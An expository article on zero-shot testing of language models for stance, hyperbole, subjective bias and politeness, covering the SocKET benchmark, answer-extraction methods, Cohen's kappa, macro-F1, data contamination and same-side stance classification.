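# Zero-shot tests of language models on stance, hyperbole, subjective bias and politeness

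## What a zero-shot judgement task asks and how it is scored

In a zero-shot judgement task, a language model receives a text, a short question about it and a fixed list of possible answers, but no solved examples. Researchers score the model's answer by comparing it with a label that people produced for the same text. The tasks covered here concern the social side of language: whether two debate arguments take the same side, whether a sentence is hyperbole, which of two sentences is biased, and whether a request is polite. In *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023) put all four into one format as part of SocKET, a collection of 58 tasks.

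A language model is a program that reads text and computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) coming next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare it to a logistic regression with thousands of automatically computed predictors and an outcome for every token in the vocabulary instead of only two. To get a judgement from the model, the tester must write a text whose likely continuation is an answer.

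### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out terms that the field still uses to describe how much data about a task a model receives. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In few-shot prompting, the weights stay fixed and the prompt contains some solved examples, usually 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, followed by the new item. One-shot prompting allows a single example. Zero-shot prompting allows none, so the model receives only an instruction in ordinary language and the item to judge.

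Examples usually help. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Zero-shot tests omit them because a model trained on a dataset also learns its accidental patterns. If the polite requests in a collection happen to be longer than the impolite ones, a fine-tuned model can judge by length and still score well. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A zero-shot model has had no chance to learn the patterns of that collection, although Brown and colleagues concede that it may have learned accidental patterns that run throughout its training text.

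Zero-shot instructions can be ambiguous because they include no examples. Even people sometimes cannot tell what a tester wants without seeing one, and Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. For instance, the question "Is it polite?" doesn't specify whose standards to use or what to compare the text with.

Early models also followed bare instructions poorly. Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a model on many different tasks phrased as instructions, largely fixed this. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written templates for each, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Without any examples in the prompt, the resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. A model trained on the same kind of data without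 the instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks.

Instruction tuning makes "zero-shot" harder to define, because a tuned model has seen many solved examples, though ideally none of the task being tested. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into clusters by type of task, and counted a task as unseen only if the tuning had left out its entire cluster. Nobody outside the company can apply that rule to a commercial model with secret training data. An outsider can confirm only that the prompt contained no examples.

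### One request from start to finish

An editor might leave a request like this invented one on another editor's discussion page: "Could you explain why you removed my paragraph? I'd like to fix whatever was wrong with it." SocKET places such a text in a template: `For the sentence: "[text]", is it polite?` The permitted answers, called label words, are "Yes" for the dataset's polite class and "No" for its impolite class.

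Suppose the model answers "Yes" and the dataset's gold label for this request, the answer counted as correct, is "polite". The tester's script records a success because the two match. The final score summarises these successes and failures over hundreds or thousands of items. The script does not record why the model answered "Yes". The model may have reacted to "could you" or to the offer in the second sentence, or it may answer "Yes" to nearly everything.

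### Two ways of reading the answer

There are two quite different procedures behind the phrase "the model answers 'Yes'".

In the first approach, the tester lets the model write and then matches the text to one of the options. This is easy if the model writes only "Yes", but harder if it writes that the request is courteous but a little impatient. The tester can search for the label words, train a classifier to sort the responses, or use a second model call to pick the closest option, as *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) does. Choi and colleagues marked every response without an appropriate label as wrong, so a model lost the same points for failing to keep to the format as for misjudging the request. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, warn that readers can hardly tell these two failures apart unless testers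 publish their extraction code and the raw outputs.

The second procedure skips the writing. The tester computes how probable each label word is as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. This always yields a valid answer, even from a model that nobody has tuned to follow instructions. It also yields a graded one, since a "Yes" that wins by 0.51 to 0.49 is visibly different from a "Yes" that wins by 0.98 to 0.02.

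It has distortions of its own, though. Each additional token adds another negative term to the sum, so long options tend to lose. In SocKET's task on how intimate a question is, "Not intimate at all" starts at a disadvantage against "Intimate". Testers often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens or bytes. Synonyms cause a different problem, which Wei and colleagues describe. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.25, "Certainly" 0.15, "Definitely" 0.10 and "No" 0.30. Half of the probability lies on agreement, but a comparison of the two label words returns "No". Their remedy was to list the options in the prompt, so that the model has reason to put its agreement into the word "Yes". (The choice of label words can shift the probabilities in other ways too, which belongs with the effects of wording.)

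The two procedures can disagree badly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave multiple-choice questions to six instruction-tuned models and compared the option whose letter had the highest probability as the first token with the option in the written response. These differed on 66.2% of opinion-survey questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Part of the gap comes from refusals, because a model can decline to answer in writing while one option letter still has a higher probability than the others. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the smallest model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its probabilities. The written responses were also hard to score. Plain string matching identified the right option in only 55% of the survey responses, against 99% for a classifier trained on hand-labelled responses. The models are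 old and the mismatch was smaller in larger models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a score is hard to interpret unless the tester states which procedure produced it.

The choice now depends largely on access to the model's probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that comparing probabilities is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while matching written answers is standard after later training. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses probabilities for models with public weights and generated text for closed models, because its testers could not obtain the closed models' probabilities. Some companies provide limited access. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 offered nothing comparable.

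Models that reason at length before answering are also easy to score wrongly. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a cap on response length cut off two reasoning models before they chose an option, which made about 95% of their responses unusable. After the testers let the models finish and asked for the choice in a fixed machine-readable format, at least 96% were usable. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have made both models look like very poor judges. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' results depend strongly on the rule for extracting the final answer.

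### Where the gold label comes from

To label a text such as the request about the removed paragraph, a research team usually writes guidelines, has several annotators label the text independently, and merges their labels by majority vote or asks an adjudicator to settle disputes. The result is the gold label. Under majority vote, the gold label is "polite" whether all five annotators chose it or only three did, and the dataset may not record the difference. Some datasets use no annotators and take the label from behaviour, for instance by treating an editor's rewording of a sentence as a sign that the original was biased.

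Gold labels contain mistakes, but on social questions annotators also sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, note that subjective language tasks often have no single right answer among people. Fang and colleagues say that where people agree only moderately, it is unrealistic to expect near-perfect agreement from a model.

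The share of items on which two annotators agree overstates their agreement, because two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators label 100 requests as follows.

| | Second annotator: polite | Second annotator: impolite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: polite | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator: impolite | 10 | 30 | 40 |
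| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 requests, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. The first annotator says "polite" 60% of the time and the second 55% of the time. If each kept to that rate but ignored the texts, both would say "polite" on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the requests and both "impolite" on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which gives a chance agreement $p_e$ of 0.51. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

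$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance lowers the score most when one class dominates. If each annotator called 90 of the 100 requests polite, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.82 would give a kappa of 0.

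### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Lopsided classes cause the same trouble when testers score a model. Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly. On a test set with 90 polite and 10 impolite requests, a system that always answers "Yes" has an accuracy of 0.90. This system is the majority baseline, and a useful model should beat it.

The F1 score looks at one class at a time. For the class "impolite", let $TP$ be the impolite requests that the model labels impolite, $FP$ the polite ones that it wrongly labels impolite, and $FN$ the impolite ones that it misses. Precision is the share of its "impolite" answers that are right, recall is the share of impolite requests that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

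$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average over all $K$ classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}.$$

The baseline, which always answers "Yes", has an F1 of 0.95 on polite requests and 0 on impolite ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Another model might find 6 of the 10 impolite requests but wrongly label 8 polite ones impolite. Its accuracy would be 0.88, slightly below the baseline's, but its F1 scores would be 0.93 and 0.50, for a macro-F1 of 0.72. The baseline therefore ranks higher on accuracy but lower on macro-F1. For most purposes the macro-F1 ranking is the right one, since the baseline never detects rudeness.

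### Reliability and validity

A test score is of interest as evidence of the property the test is meant to measure, such as the perception of politeness. This property is called the construct. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct.

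Fang and colleagues asked a model to rate how specific students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2, and compared ten of its ratings with those of experts. The model was one point too high on seven conversations and too low on none. In one of the seven, its written explanation praised the goal for being measurable and actionable, which are different properties from being specific. Running the same prompt again would probably have produced much the same ratings, so a reliability check alone would not have revealed that the model was measuring a related construct instead of specificity.

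### Three meanings of "sharing human social perception"

The four tasks are usually meant to test some version of the claim that a model perceives language socially as people do. That claim could mean at least three things, and the standard score is direct evidence for only one of them.

*Majority agreement* means that the model gives the answer most people give. Accuracy and macro-F1 against voted gold labels measure this.

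*Spread agreement* means that the model's probabilities match how people's answers divide. Suppose ten people read a blunt request, and six call it polite and four impolite. Asked whether the request is polite, a model that puts 0.99 on "Yes" matches the majority answer but not the split, which would require about 0.6. To test spread agreement, researchers need datasets that keep the whole distribution of annotators' answers, called a soft label, rather than only the majority answer.

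*Cue agreement* means that the model responds to the same features of the text and situation as people do. "Please" may sound courteous from a stranger but impatient from a colleague who is asking for the third time. A model that relied only on the word "please" would miss this difference, but it could still match the majority on most items if polite requests in the dataset usually contain the word. Choi and colleagues warn that good results on social-language tasks in general may rest on statistical and syntactic patterns. One can test for cue agreement directly by changing one cue at a time, asking both people and the model again, and checking whether their judgements change in the same way.

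A model that matches the spread of human answers on every item also matches the majority answer, but a model can match the majority without matching the spread. Neither kind of match guarantees that the model reacts to the same cues as people, and reacting to the same cues doesn't guarantee either match. For example, a model could react to exactly the same cues as people but use a slightly higher threshold for "polite", and so score poorly on a test set full of borderline requests.

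## The SocKET benchmark and how models scored on it

Researchers used to study social properties of language such as politeness, humour and empathy separately, with a different dataset and model for each. Choi and colleagues gathered such datasets into SocKET to compare models across all of them and to test whether learning one kind of social judgement helps with another.

### From 35 datasets to 58 tasks

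SocKET's five categories came from a review of linguistics, communication studies and psychology: humour and sarcasm, offensiveness, sentiment and emotion, trustworthiness, and "other social factors" such as politeness and empathy. The researchers then searched the datasets that six conferences and workshops on language processing had published since 2015, and listed more than 100 candidate datasets and tasks. To remove tasks that left little room for progress, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, on the candidates and dropped any task where it scored above 0.95 on the test items. The benchmark has 58 tasks from 35 datasets.

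The cut-off removes only tasks that are easy for BERT, so some tasks that are easy for stronger models remain. DeBERTa-v3, a better model of similar size, scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on four of the remaining tasks after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model can score below 0.95 because the judgement is subtle, because annotators disagreed about the labels, or because the dataset has few training examples. The cut-off therefore tends to keep noisy and small datasets as well as difficult ones.

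Choi and colleagues deleted duplicates and unlabelled items, then divided each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for testing and 10% for checking progress during training. If a dataset was already split in other proportions, they pooled and shuffled its items before dividing them again. SocKET has about 2.6 million items, 269,246 of them for testing. Running a large model on that many is expensive, so a reduced version has at most 1,000 test items per task. On the 32 tasks with more than 1,000 test items, DeBERTa's scores on the full and reduced test sets correlated at 0.997.

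Offensiveness is the largest category, with 24 tasks, followed by sentiment and emotion with 13, trustworthiness with ten, other social factors with six, and humour and sarcasm with five. Seven of the offensiveness tasks are different questions about the same collection of posts, and six more are different questions about a single collection of online comments.

### The question for each task

Each task has a single handwritten prompt. The prompts for the four judgements and their places in the benchmark are as follows.

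| Judgement | SocKET category | Question | Label words | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | Sentiment and emotion | For the sentences: "[text a]" and "[text b]", are they on the same side? | Yes; No | 175 |
| Hyperbole | Trustworthiness | For the sentence: "[text]", is it a hyperbole? | Yes; No | 3,226 |
| Subjective bias | Trustworthiness | For the sentence: "[text a]" and "[text b]", which one is biased? | the first sentence is biased; the second sentence is biased | 93,790 |
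| Politeness | Other social factors | For the sentence: "[text]", is it polite? | Yes; No | 320 and 10,956 (two datasets) |

None of these prompts defines its key word. The same-side question also omits the topic of the debate, so the model has to infer it from the two texts.

SocKET's grouping of tasks is debatable. Politeness is under social factors because it depends on social distance, power and solidarity between people. The trustworthiness category covers impartiality, deception, propaganda, rumours and bragging, and also includes hyperbole as another way of not speaking plainly. Same-side pairs are an odd fit for sentiment and emotion, since two people can argue for the same position in opposite moods. A category average can therefore misrepresent how well a model makes a particular judgement. After fine-tuning, DeBERTa scored 0.96 on the bias pairs but only 0.58 on telling whether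 the sender of a message was lying, and both scores count towards its trustworthiness average.

### The scores of 2023

Choi and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, plus GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI had not published. These selected results show each model's average score across all 58 tasks and the share of items on which it gave a permitted answer.

| System | Weights (billions) | Average score | Usable answers |
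|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | – | 0.32 | – |
| Majority baseline | – | 0.32 | – |
| BLOOM | 7 | 0.28 | 91% |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 0.29 | 99% |
| OPT | 13 | 0.31 | 64% |
| T5 | 11 | 0.32 | 64% |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.38 | 80% |
| LLaMA | 13 | 0.40 | 53% |
| BLOOMZ | 7 | 0.48 | 99% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 11 | 0.55 | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 0.56 | 98% |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.1 | 0.73 | – |

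Many of the zero-shot models scored about the same as random answers. The two that stood out, FLAN-T5-XXL and GPT-3.5, had both been instruction-tuned, and two comparisons suggest that the tuning explains much of their advantage. BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, scored 0.48 against BLOOM's 0.28, and FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned T5, scored 0.55 against T5's 0.32. Part of the T5 gain must come from learning to answer in the right form, since the share of usable answers rose from 64% to 98%. BLOOM already gave usable answers 91% of the time, so most of its gain must have another cause.

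Within model families, the number of weights correlated only weakly with average score (0.266, p = .08, short of the usual threshold for significance). A FLAN-T5 with 0.78 billion weights scored 0.49, well above the 13-billion-weight LLaMA. But the weak correlation comes from a mixture of tuned and untuned models, all small by today's standards, and many of the untuned ones lost points by not answering the question. Larger models did score higher in the FLAN-T5 and BLOOMZ families, where nearly every answer was usable.

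DeBERTa's 0.73 is not a fair measure of how far GPT-3.5 fell short in social perception, because DeBERTa learned from 80% of each dataset, including any shortcuts in it, while GPT-3.5 was given only a one-sentence instruction. The gap shows that the labels are more predictable than GPT-3.5's answers suggested, but DeBERTa may have predicted them without making the intended judgement.

### What an unusable answer costs

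SocKET counts unusable answers as wrong. A model that answers half the items in the right form and gets 80% of those right is therefore only 40% accurate, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no task.

This affects comparisons such as the one between the two LLaMA models. The larger model's average was only slightly higher, 0.40 against 0.38, but it gave usable answers on only 53% of items, compared with 80% for the smaller one. It must therefore have done considerably better on the items it did answer. Someone choosing a model to label data might reasonably prefer the smaller one, because unusable labels are no help, but the averages are a poor guide to which model is better at recognising rudeness.

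Llama 2 chat scored below random guessing even though it gave usable answers 99% of the time, so badly formed answers can't explain its low score. It may have called too many texts offensive, since it averaged 0.27 on the offensiveness tasks, where random answers got 0.35. On a task where very few texts are threats, a model that nearly always answers "Yes" has a macro-F1 close to 0, while a model that always answers "No" gets about 0.5.

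GPT-3.5 also did poorly on the four tasks that compare two texts. It averaged 0.49, slightly below the 0.51 for random answers, and only 80% of its answers were usable. Two of these tasks are in the humour and offensiveness categories, where nearly all its answers were usable, and a third is in sentiment and emotion, where 99% were. Most of the unusable answers therefore probably came from the bias pairs, whose labels are whole clauses instead of "Yes" and "No". If so, the answer format explains much of the poor result on pairs. DeBERTa doesn't have this problem because a fine-tuned classifier can only return one of the permitted classes, so the rule on unusable answers lowers scores only for prompted models.

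### What the average is an average of

The 58 scores do not share a scale. For most tasks the score is macro-F1. For tasks that ask for a rating, such as how humorous a sentence is from 0 to 5, Choi and colleagues computed the correlation $r$ between the model's ratings and people's, and rescaled it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{r + 1}{2}.$$

Model ratings that are uncorrelated with people's ratings ($r = 0$) score 0.5. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.67 on the rating tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.34. Random answers score about 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no task, 0.04 on a task with 20 possible emojis, and 0 on the three tasks that ask the model to mark a passage in a text. A score of 0.5 can therefore indicate no ability or a good deal of it, depending on the task.

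A rough way to account for chance is to divide a system's improvement over the random score by the maximum possible improvement, much as Cohen's kappa does for agreement between annotators. This gives GPT-3.5 (0.56 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 35%, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa about 60%. These percentages still summarize scores that are already summaries. They also assume that a perfect score is attainable, which it isn't where annotators disagree, and the results include no human score to indicate a realistic maximum.

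SocKET's overall average counts each task equally, so the 175 same-side pairs have the same weight as a task with 200,000 comments. Offensiveness makes up 41% of the average because it has 24 of the 58 tasks. The four judgements discussed here account for five tasks (politeness has two datasets), or under 9%, so a model could improve greatly on all of them and hardly change its average. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can hide such differences, and they also report averages by category and task type.

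### A second evaluation, with a different design

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 models on 25 tasks to find out whether social scientists could use such models as annotators. Twenty of the tasks require labels, and five require written explanations or rewordings. Several of the tasks, including stance, politeness, humour, emotion and empathy, resemble those in SocKET.

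The design used by Ziems and colleagues avoids two weaknesses of SocKET. For each task, the author who knew it best wrote a prompt, GPT-3.5 paraphrased it four times, and the reported score is the average across all five versions. They also presented the options as lettered choices, restricted the output to valid answers where a model's interface allowed it, and otherwise made valid answers more probable. They tested at most 500 items per task and scored the labels by macro-F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

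The best zero-shot scores varied widely by task. FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-weight relative of FLAN-T5, scored 77.4 at detecting misinformation in headlines and 70.8 on emotions in tweets. GPT-4 scored 76.0 on the stance of tweets about Donald Trump. On empathy in replies to people seeking support online, the best model scored 35.9, where guessing gives 33.3. A fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large, beat the best zero-shot model on most tasks. Some of the exceptions are less impressive because RoBERTa-large had learned little or nothing. On stance, it scored 36.1, where guessing gives 33.3.

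The attempt to prevent unusable answers seems not to have worked on every task. GPT-4 scored 6.4 on empathy, while a system that gives the same answer to every item would score 16.7 on three equally common classes. GPT-4 therefore either gave many unusable answers, which is more likely, or was wrong unusually often. Its score of 3.7 on types of implicit hate looks similar, so it is risky to treat these scores as measurements of GPT-4's judgement.

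Ziems and colleagues computed kappa between the best model and the gold labels on 17 tasks. It was between 0.40 and 0.65 on eight tasks, which they call moderate to good, and 0.15 or lower on five. The results for stance, politeness and power are less certain because their tables of F1 and of agreement list different best models for these tasks. On misinformation, the model's kappa was 0.55, higher than the 0.51 between human annotators. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the human figure compares individual annotators with each other, while the model's figure compares it with a final label, which should contain less of any one person's noise.

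Ziems and colleagues examined a sample of 50 tweets for which no model predicted the labeled emotion, and judged at least 18 of the labels to be wrong. Overall, they recommended using a model as one annotator among several, with people checking the results, rather than as a replacement for people.

Adding three or five solved examples to the prompt gave the FLAN models only inconsistent gains, so the lack of examples was not the main limit on their performance. Within the FLAN family, each tenfold increase in size brought a median gain of 5 points, whereas OpenAI's oldest GPT-3 series gained almost nothing from size. The second version of OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, which was trained on different data, scored 11 points higher than the first. Size seems to help once a model can follow the instruction, and SocKET's correlation between size and score is probably weak because it includes models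 that have not reached that point.

### Tuning a model on the social tasks themselves

*SOCIALITE-LLAMA* (Dey, V Ganesan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether instruction tuning on social tasks helps more than general instruction tuning, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers wrote instructions for 20 tasks from the SocKET collection, including same-side stance, hyperbole, subjective bias and politeness. They trained the model on about 108,000 examples, at an estimated computing cost of $33.60.

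With no examples in its prompt, Socialite-Llama scored higher than a DeBERTa model trained on all SocKET tasks at once on nine of the 14 tasks available for comparison, and Dey and colleagues count a tenth task as a tie. They call this result zero-shot, but Socialite-Llama had been trained on those tasks, so the fair comparison is with other fine-tuned models. The choice of DeBERTa version also matters a little, because training on all tasks at once lowered its score on some of them. On hyperbole, the version trained on that task alone scored 0.74, while Socialite-Llama and the all-tasks version each scored 0.69. Some test sets are also tiny, such as the one for same-side stance, which has 17 pairs, so a single pair changes accuracy by about six points.

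The six tasks that Socialite-Llama had not trained on are more informative about social perception in general. They cover hate speech, irony, a second politeness dataset, optimism, complaints, and agreement between texts. With no examples in the prompt, Socialite-Llama averaged 51 on these tasks, compared with 24 for the original Llama 2. Dey and colleagues conclude that the tuning produced generalised social understanding.

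But the original model's zero-shot scores are too low to be a sensible baseline. On the second politeness dataset it scored 1.2, although a model that always answers "polite" would get more than 30. With 15 solved examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, the same model scored 58.6, so it evidently could make the distinction to some degree but had failed to produce usable answers. When both models received 15 examples, their averages over the six tasks were 55 and 53. Socialite-Llama was ahead on four tasks but far behind on hate speech, at 42 against 69. Most of the apparent gain on new tasks therefore came from producing usable answers, and there is little evidence of a broader improvement in social judgement.

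### What is known of newer models

The table Choi and colleagues published stops at GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and general capabilities have advanced greatly since then. The evidence about later models comes from other benchmarks with different tasks and scales, so it can't be directly compared with the SocKET scores, though it does suggest which of the 2023 results are out of date.

Song and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance, but had difficulty with sarcasm. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) used 2,221 real conversations from a social networking app, and people annotated the output of eight models on 312 of them. The best models reasoned about the social situation better than a human expert, but wrote worse replies than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step sometimes made the results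 worse. SocKET's tasks are closer to reasoning about a social situation than to writing replies, since the model only classifies texts and never responds to them.

Model size and family still make a large difference. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) covers forms of address, kinship terms and social customs in Bangladesh. On kinship terms, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 32%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 51% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92%. Accuracy rose with size much more clearly than on SocKET, although knowing the right kinship term depends more on cultural knowledge than on noticing tone.

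Models also have room to improve on other recent tests. In *ZenGen* (2026), a test of 20 models on a new set of social questions, the median gap between the best score by any model and full marks was 27.6%, though some of that gap may reflect disagreement about the right answer instead of model error. *SocialArena* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, describes the social intelligence of current models as an open question. Today's leading models would very likely beat GPT-3.5 on SocKET by a wide margin, if only because they rarely fail to choose from a list of options. It is harder to guess how close they would come to the highest score that the labels allow.

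### Whether "zero-shot" means unseen

A model that gets no examples in its prompt may still have been trained on the same task during instruction tuning, or on the same texts, with or without their labels.

FLAN-T5, the best open model in SocKET's table, may have practiced on some of the benchmark's tasks during training. Choi and colleagues suspect that it did well because its training covered more than 1,000 tasks. It may have learned to follow instructions in general, or some of those tasks may have come from the same datasets as SocKET's, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Dey and colleagues say that the large general-purpose collections, including FLAN's and Super-NaturalInstructions (a set of more than 1,600 tasks), contain no significant amount of social science tasks. But even a small proportion of 1,600 tasks could include several of SocKET's 35 sources. At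 least one source, a set of film-review sentences called the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is both a SocKET task and part of the original FLAN collection.

The results of Ziems and colleagues hint at the same thing. On emotions in tweets, a FLAN-T5 with 250 million weights scored 63.8, and GPT-4 scored 50.6. One natural explanation is that the smaller model had already been trained on that dataset or a close relative, though differences in how the models handle the prompt could also produce the gap. Because SocKET reshuffled the data, even a developer who trained only on a dataset's original training portion may have used items that later ended up in SocKET's test portion.

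Models have almost certainly seen the texts for some tasks in training, because many of the datasets consist of public web text. This usually reveals little about the labels. For example, a request's politeness label is not written next to it. The bias pairs are an exception, because they come from Wikipedia edits and the neutral version is the one the editor left in the article. A model trained on later copies of Wikipedia may be more familiar with that version and could choose it for that reason, without detecting the bias.

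SocKET's labels are also public, in packaged files that have been online since 2023. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that most, if not all, public test sets with answers eventually end up in common pretraining data. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) used stance detection as a case study. They argued that researchers could neither rule out contamination in ChatGPT nor count on testing the same system twice, because the model was closed and OpenAI kept updating it. Contamination is a direct concern for GPT-4's 76.0 on stance, the highest score by an OpenAI model in the evaluation by Ziems and colleagues, because that dataset had been public since 2016.

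Contamination is a weaker objection to the low scores of 2023 than to high scores from newer models. If GPT-3.5's training data included some of the answers and it still averaged 0.56, it would have averaged at best 0.56 without them. A near-perfect SocKET score from a model trained in 2026 could come from skill or memorization, and a tester would need newly written and labelled items to find out which.

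## Judging whether two debate arguments take the same side

A stance is a position for or against something, such as a policy, a person or a claim. Testers ask language models about stance in two formats. In one, they name a target and ask whether a text favours it, opposes it or does neither. In the other, which SocKET uses, they show two arguments and ask only whether both are on the same side.

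*Same Side Stance Classification Task* (Ollinger, Dumani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about nuclear power that shows why the judgement can be hard. One argument is that renewable sources will eventually replace fossil fuel and nuclear energy. Another is that people should avoid the danger of radioactive contamination. They take the same side but have almost no words in common. A third argument, that nuclear energy is a cheap alternative to fossil fuels, shares much of its vocabulary with the first but opposes it. To sort the three correctly, a reader has to know that nuclear plants can cause contamination, which none of the texts mentions.

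### Why researchers proposed the pair format

*Same Side Stance Classification* reports on a competition that Stein, Ajjour and colleagues ran in 2019, in which nine teams built systems for the same data. An ordinary stance classifier has to learn which words signal support or opposition on a particular topic, so it is unreliable on other topics. Stein and colleagues hoped that a same-side classifier could judge how similar two arguments are without this knowledge, so that a single system might work on any topic.

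Stance can be described as a function $\sigma$ that assigns each argument the value pro or con, relative to some thesis. Two arguments $A_1$ and $A_2$ are on the same side if $\sigma(A_1) = \sigma(A_2)$. A system that can compute $\sigma$ can also determine whether two arguments are on the same side, so same-side classification is at most as hard as ordinary stance classification. The reverse doesn't hold, because a perfect same-side system could sort a debate into two camps without identifying which camp supports the thesis.

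An easier task in this sense can still produce lower scores. Suppose a system judges each argument separately, is right with probability $a$, and makes its errors independently. It gets the pair right if both judgements are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{pair correct}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

If a model judges the side of each argument separately and its errors are independent, 90% accuracy on single arguments gives 82% accuracy on pairs, and 80% gives only 68%. Scores in the two formats are therefore not directly comparable, and a model with a mediocre score on pairs may still judge single arguments fairly well.

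Emotional wording seems to be a poor guide to whether two arguments take the same side. A team from Halle entered three systems in the 2019 competition, one of which relied on lists of positive and negative words. The team's best system reached 54% accuracy when training and test topics were the same and 50% when they differed, about the same as guessing.

### Labels taken from debate portals

The arguments came from the corpus behind args.me, a search engine for arguments, which at the time held 387,606 arguments from 59,637 online debates. The corpus records whether each argument is for or against the proposition being debated. Stein and colleagues used debates about abortion and gay marriage. They removed posts with fewer than four words of reasoning, since these were often remarks like "I win" or "I accept", and kept 9,426 arguments on abortion and 4,480 on gay marriage. They then formed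 all possible pairs within each debate and labelled a pair "same side" if both posts were pro or both were con.

Both arguments had to come from the same debate because two pro arguments can disagree if their debates have opposing propositions. For example, an argument for "abortion should be legalized" and an argument for "abortion should be banned" are both pro.

The gold label records which side each contributor was arguing, and no annotator judged any of the pairs. This made it easy to produce 63,903 training pairs for the two topics, but the label describes the contributor's role in the debate rather than the content of the post. Someone arguing against a proposition may use a post to concede a point, ask for a definition or complain about the opponent, and that post still counts as con. Some debates also had a title as bare as "abortion", which leaves room for misunderstanding about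 what "pro" means. A careful reader could therefore understand both texts and still fail to recover the label. The competition's results include no human score, so it is hard to tell how common such pairs are.

### High scores from recurring arguments

The best systems in the competition reached 77% accuracy when they were trained and tested on both abortion and gay marriage, and 73% when they were trained on abortion and tested on gay marriage. Stein and colleagues concluded from the small gap that same-side classification without topic knowledge was feasible. They also warned that models of this type had exploited accidental patterns in a related dataset, and suggested investigating what the systems had learned.

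Körner, Wiedemann and colleagues (2021) found in *On Classifying whether Two Texts are on the Same Side* that splitting the pairs at random lets the same argument appear in both the training and test data, even though each pair appears in only one. An argument from a debate with $n$ arguments can appear in up to $n - 1$ pairs, so if one of its pairs is in the test data, many others are probably in the training data. When Körner and colleagues held out 10% of the official training pairs on both topics as a test set, the model had already seen both arguments of 97.4% of the test pairs in other pairs.

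If training pairs show that A and B are on the same side and that B and C are on different sides, a model can correctly label A and C as being on different sides without comparing their texts. A fine-tuned model makes this deduction only implicitly. According to Körner and colleagues, training moves the model's internal representations of same-side arguments closer together and those of opposing arguments further apart, until each large debate forms two separate clusters. The largest debate contributed 17,187 training pairs made from 251 arguments. Accuracy was nearly 100% on test pairs from the five largest debates, but on small debates it fell to the level the model reached on entirely new arguments.

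To measure the effect, they formed all possible pairs again, split them in several ways, and trained ALBERT on each split. ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT that had done best in their earlier comparison.

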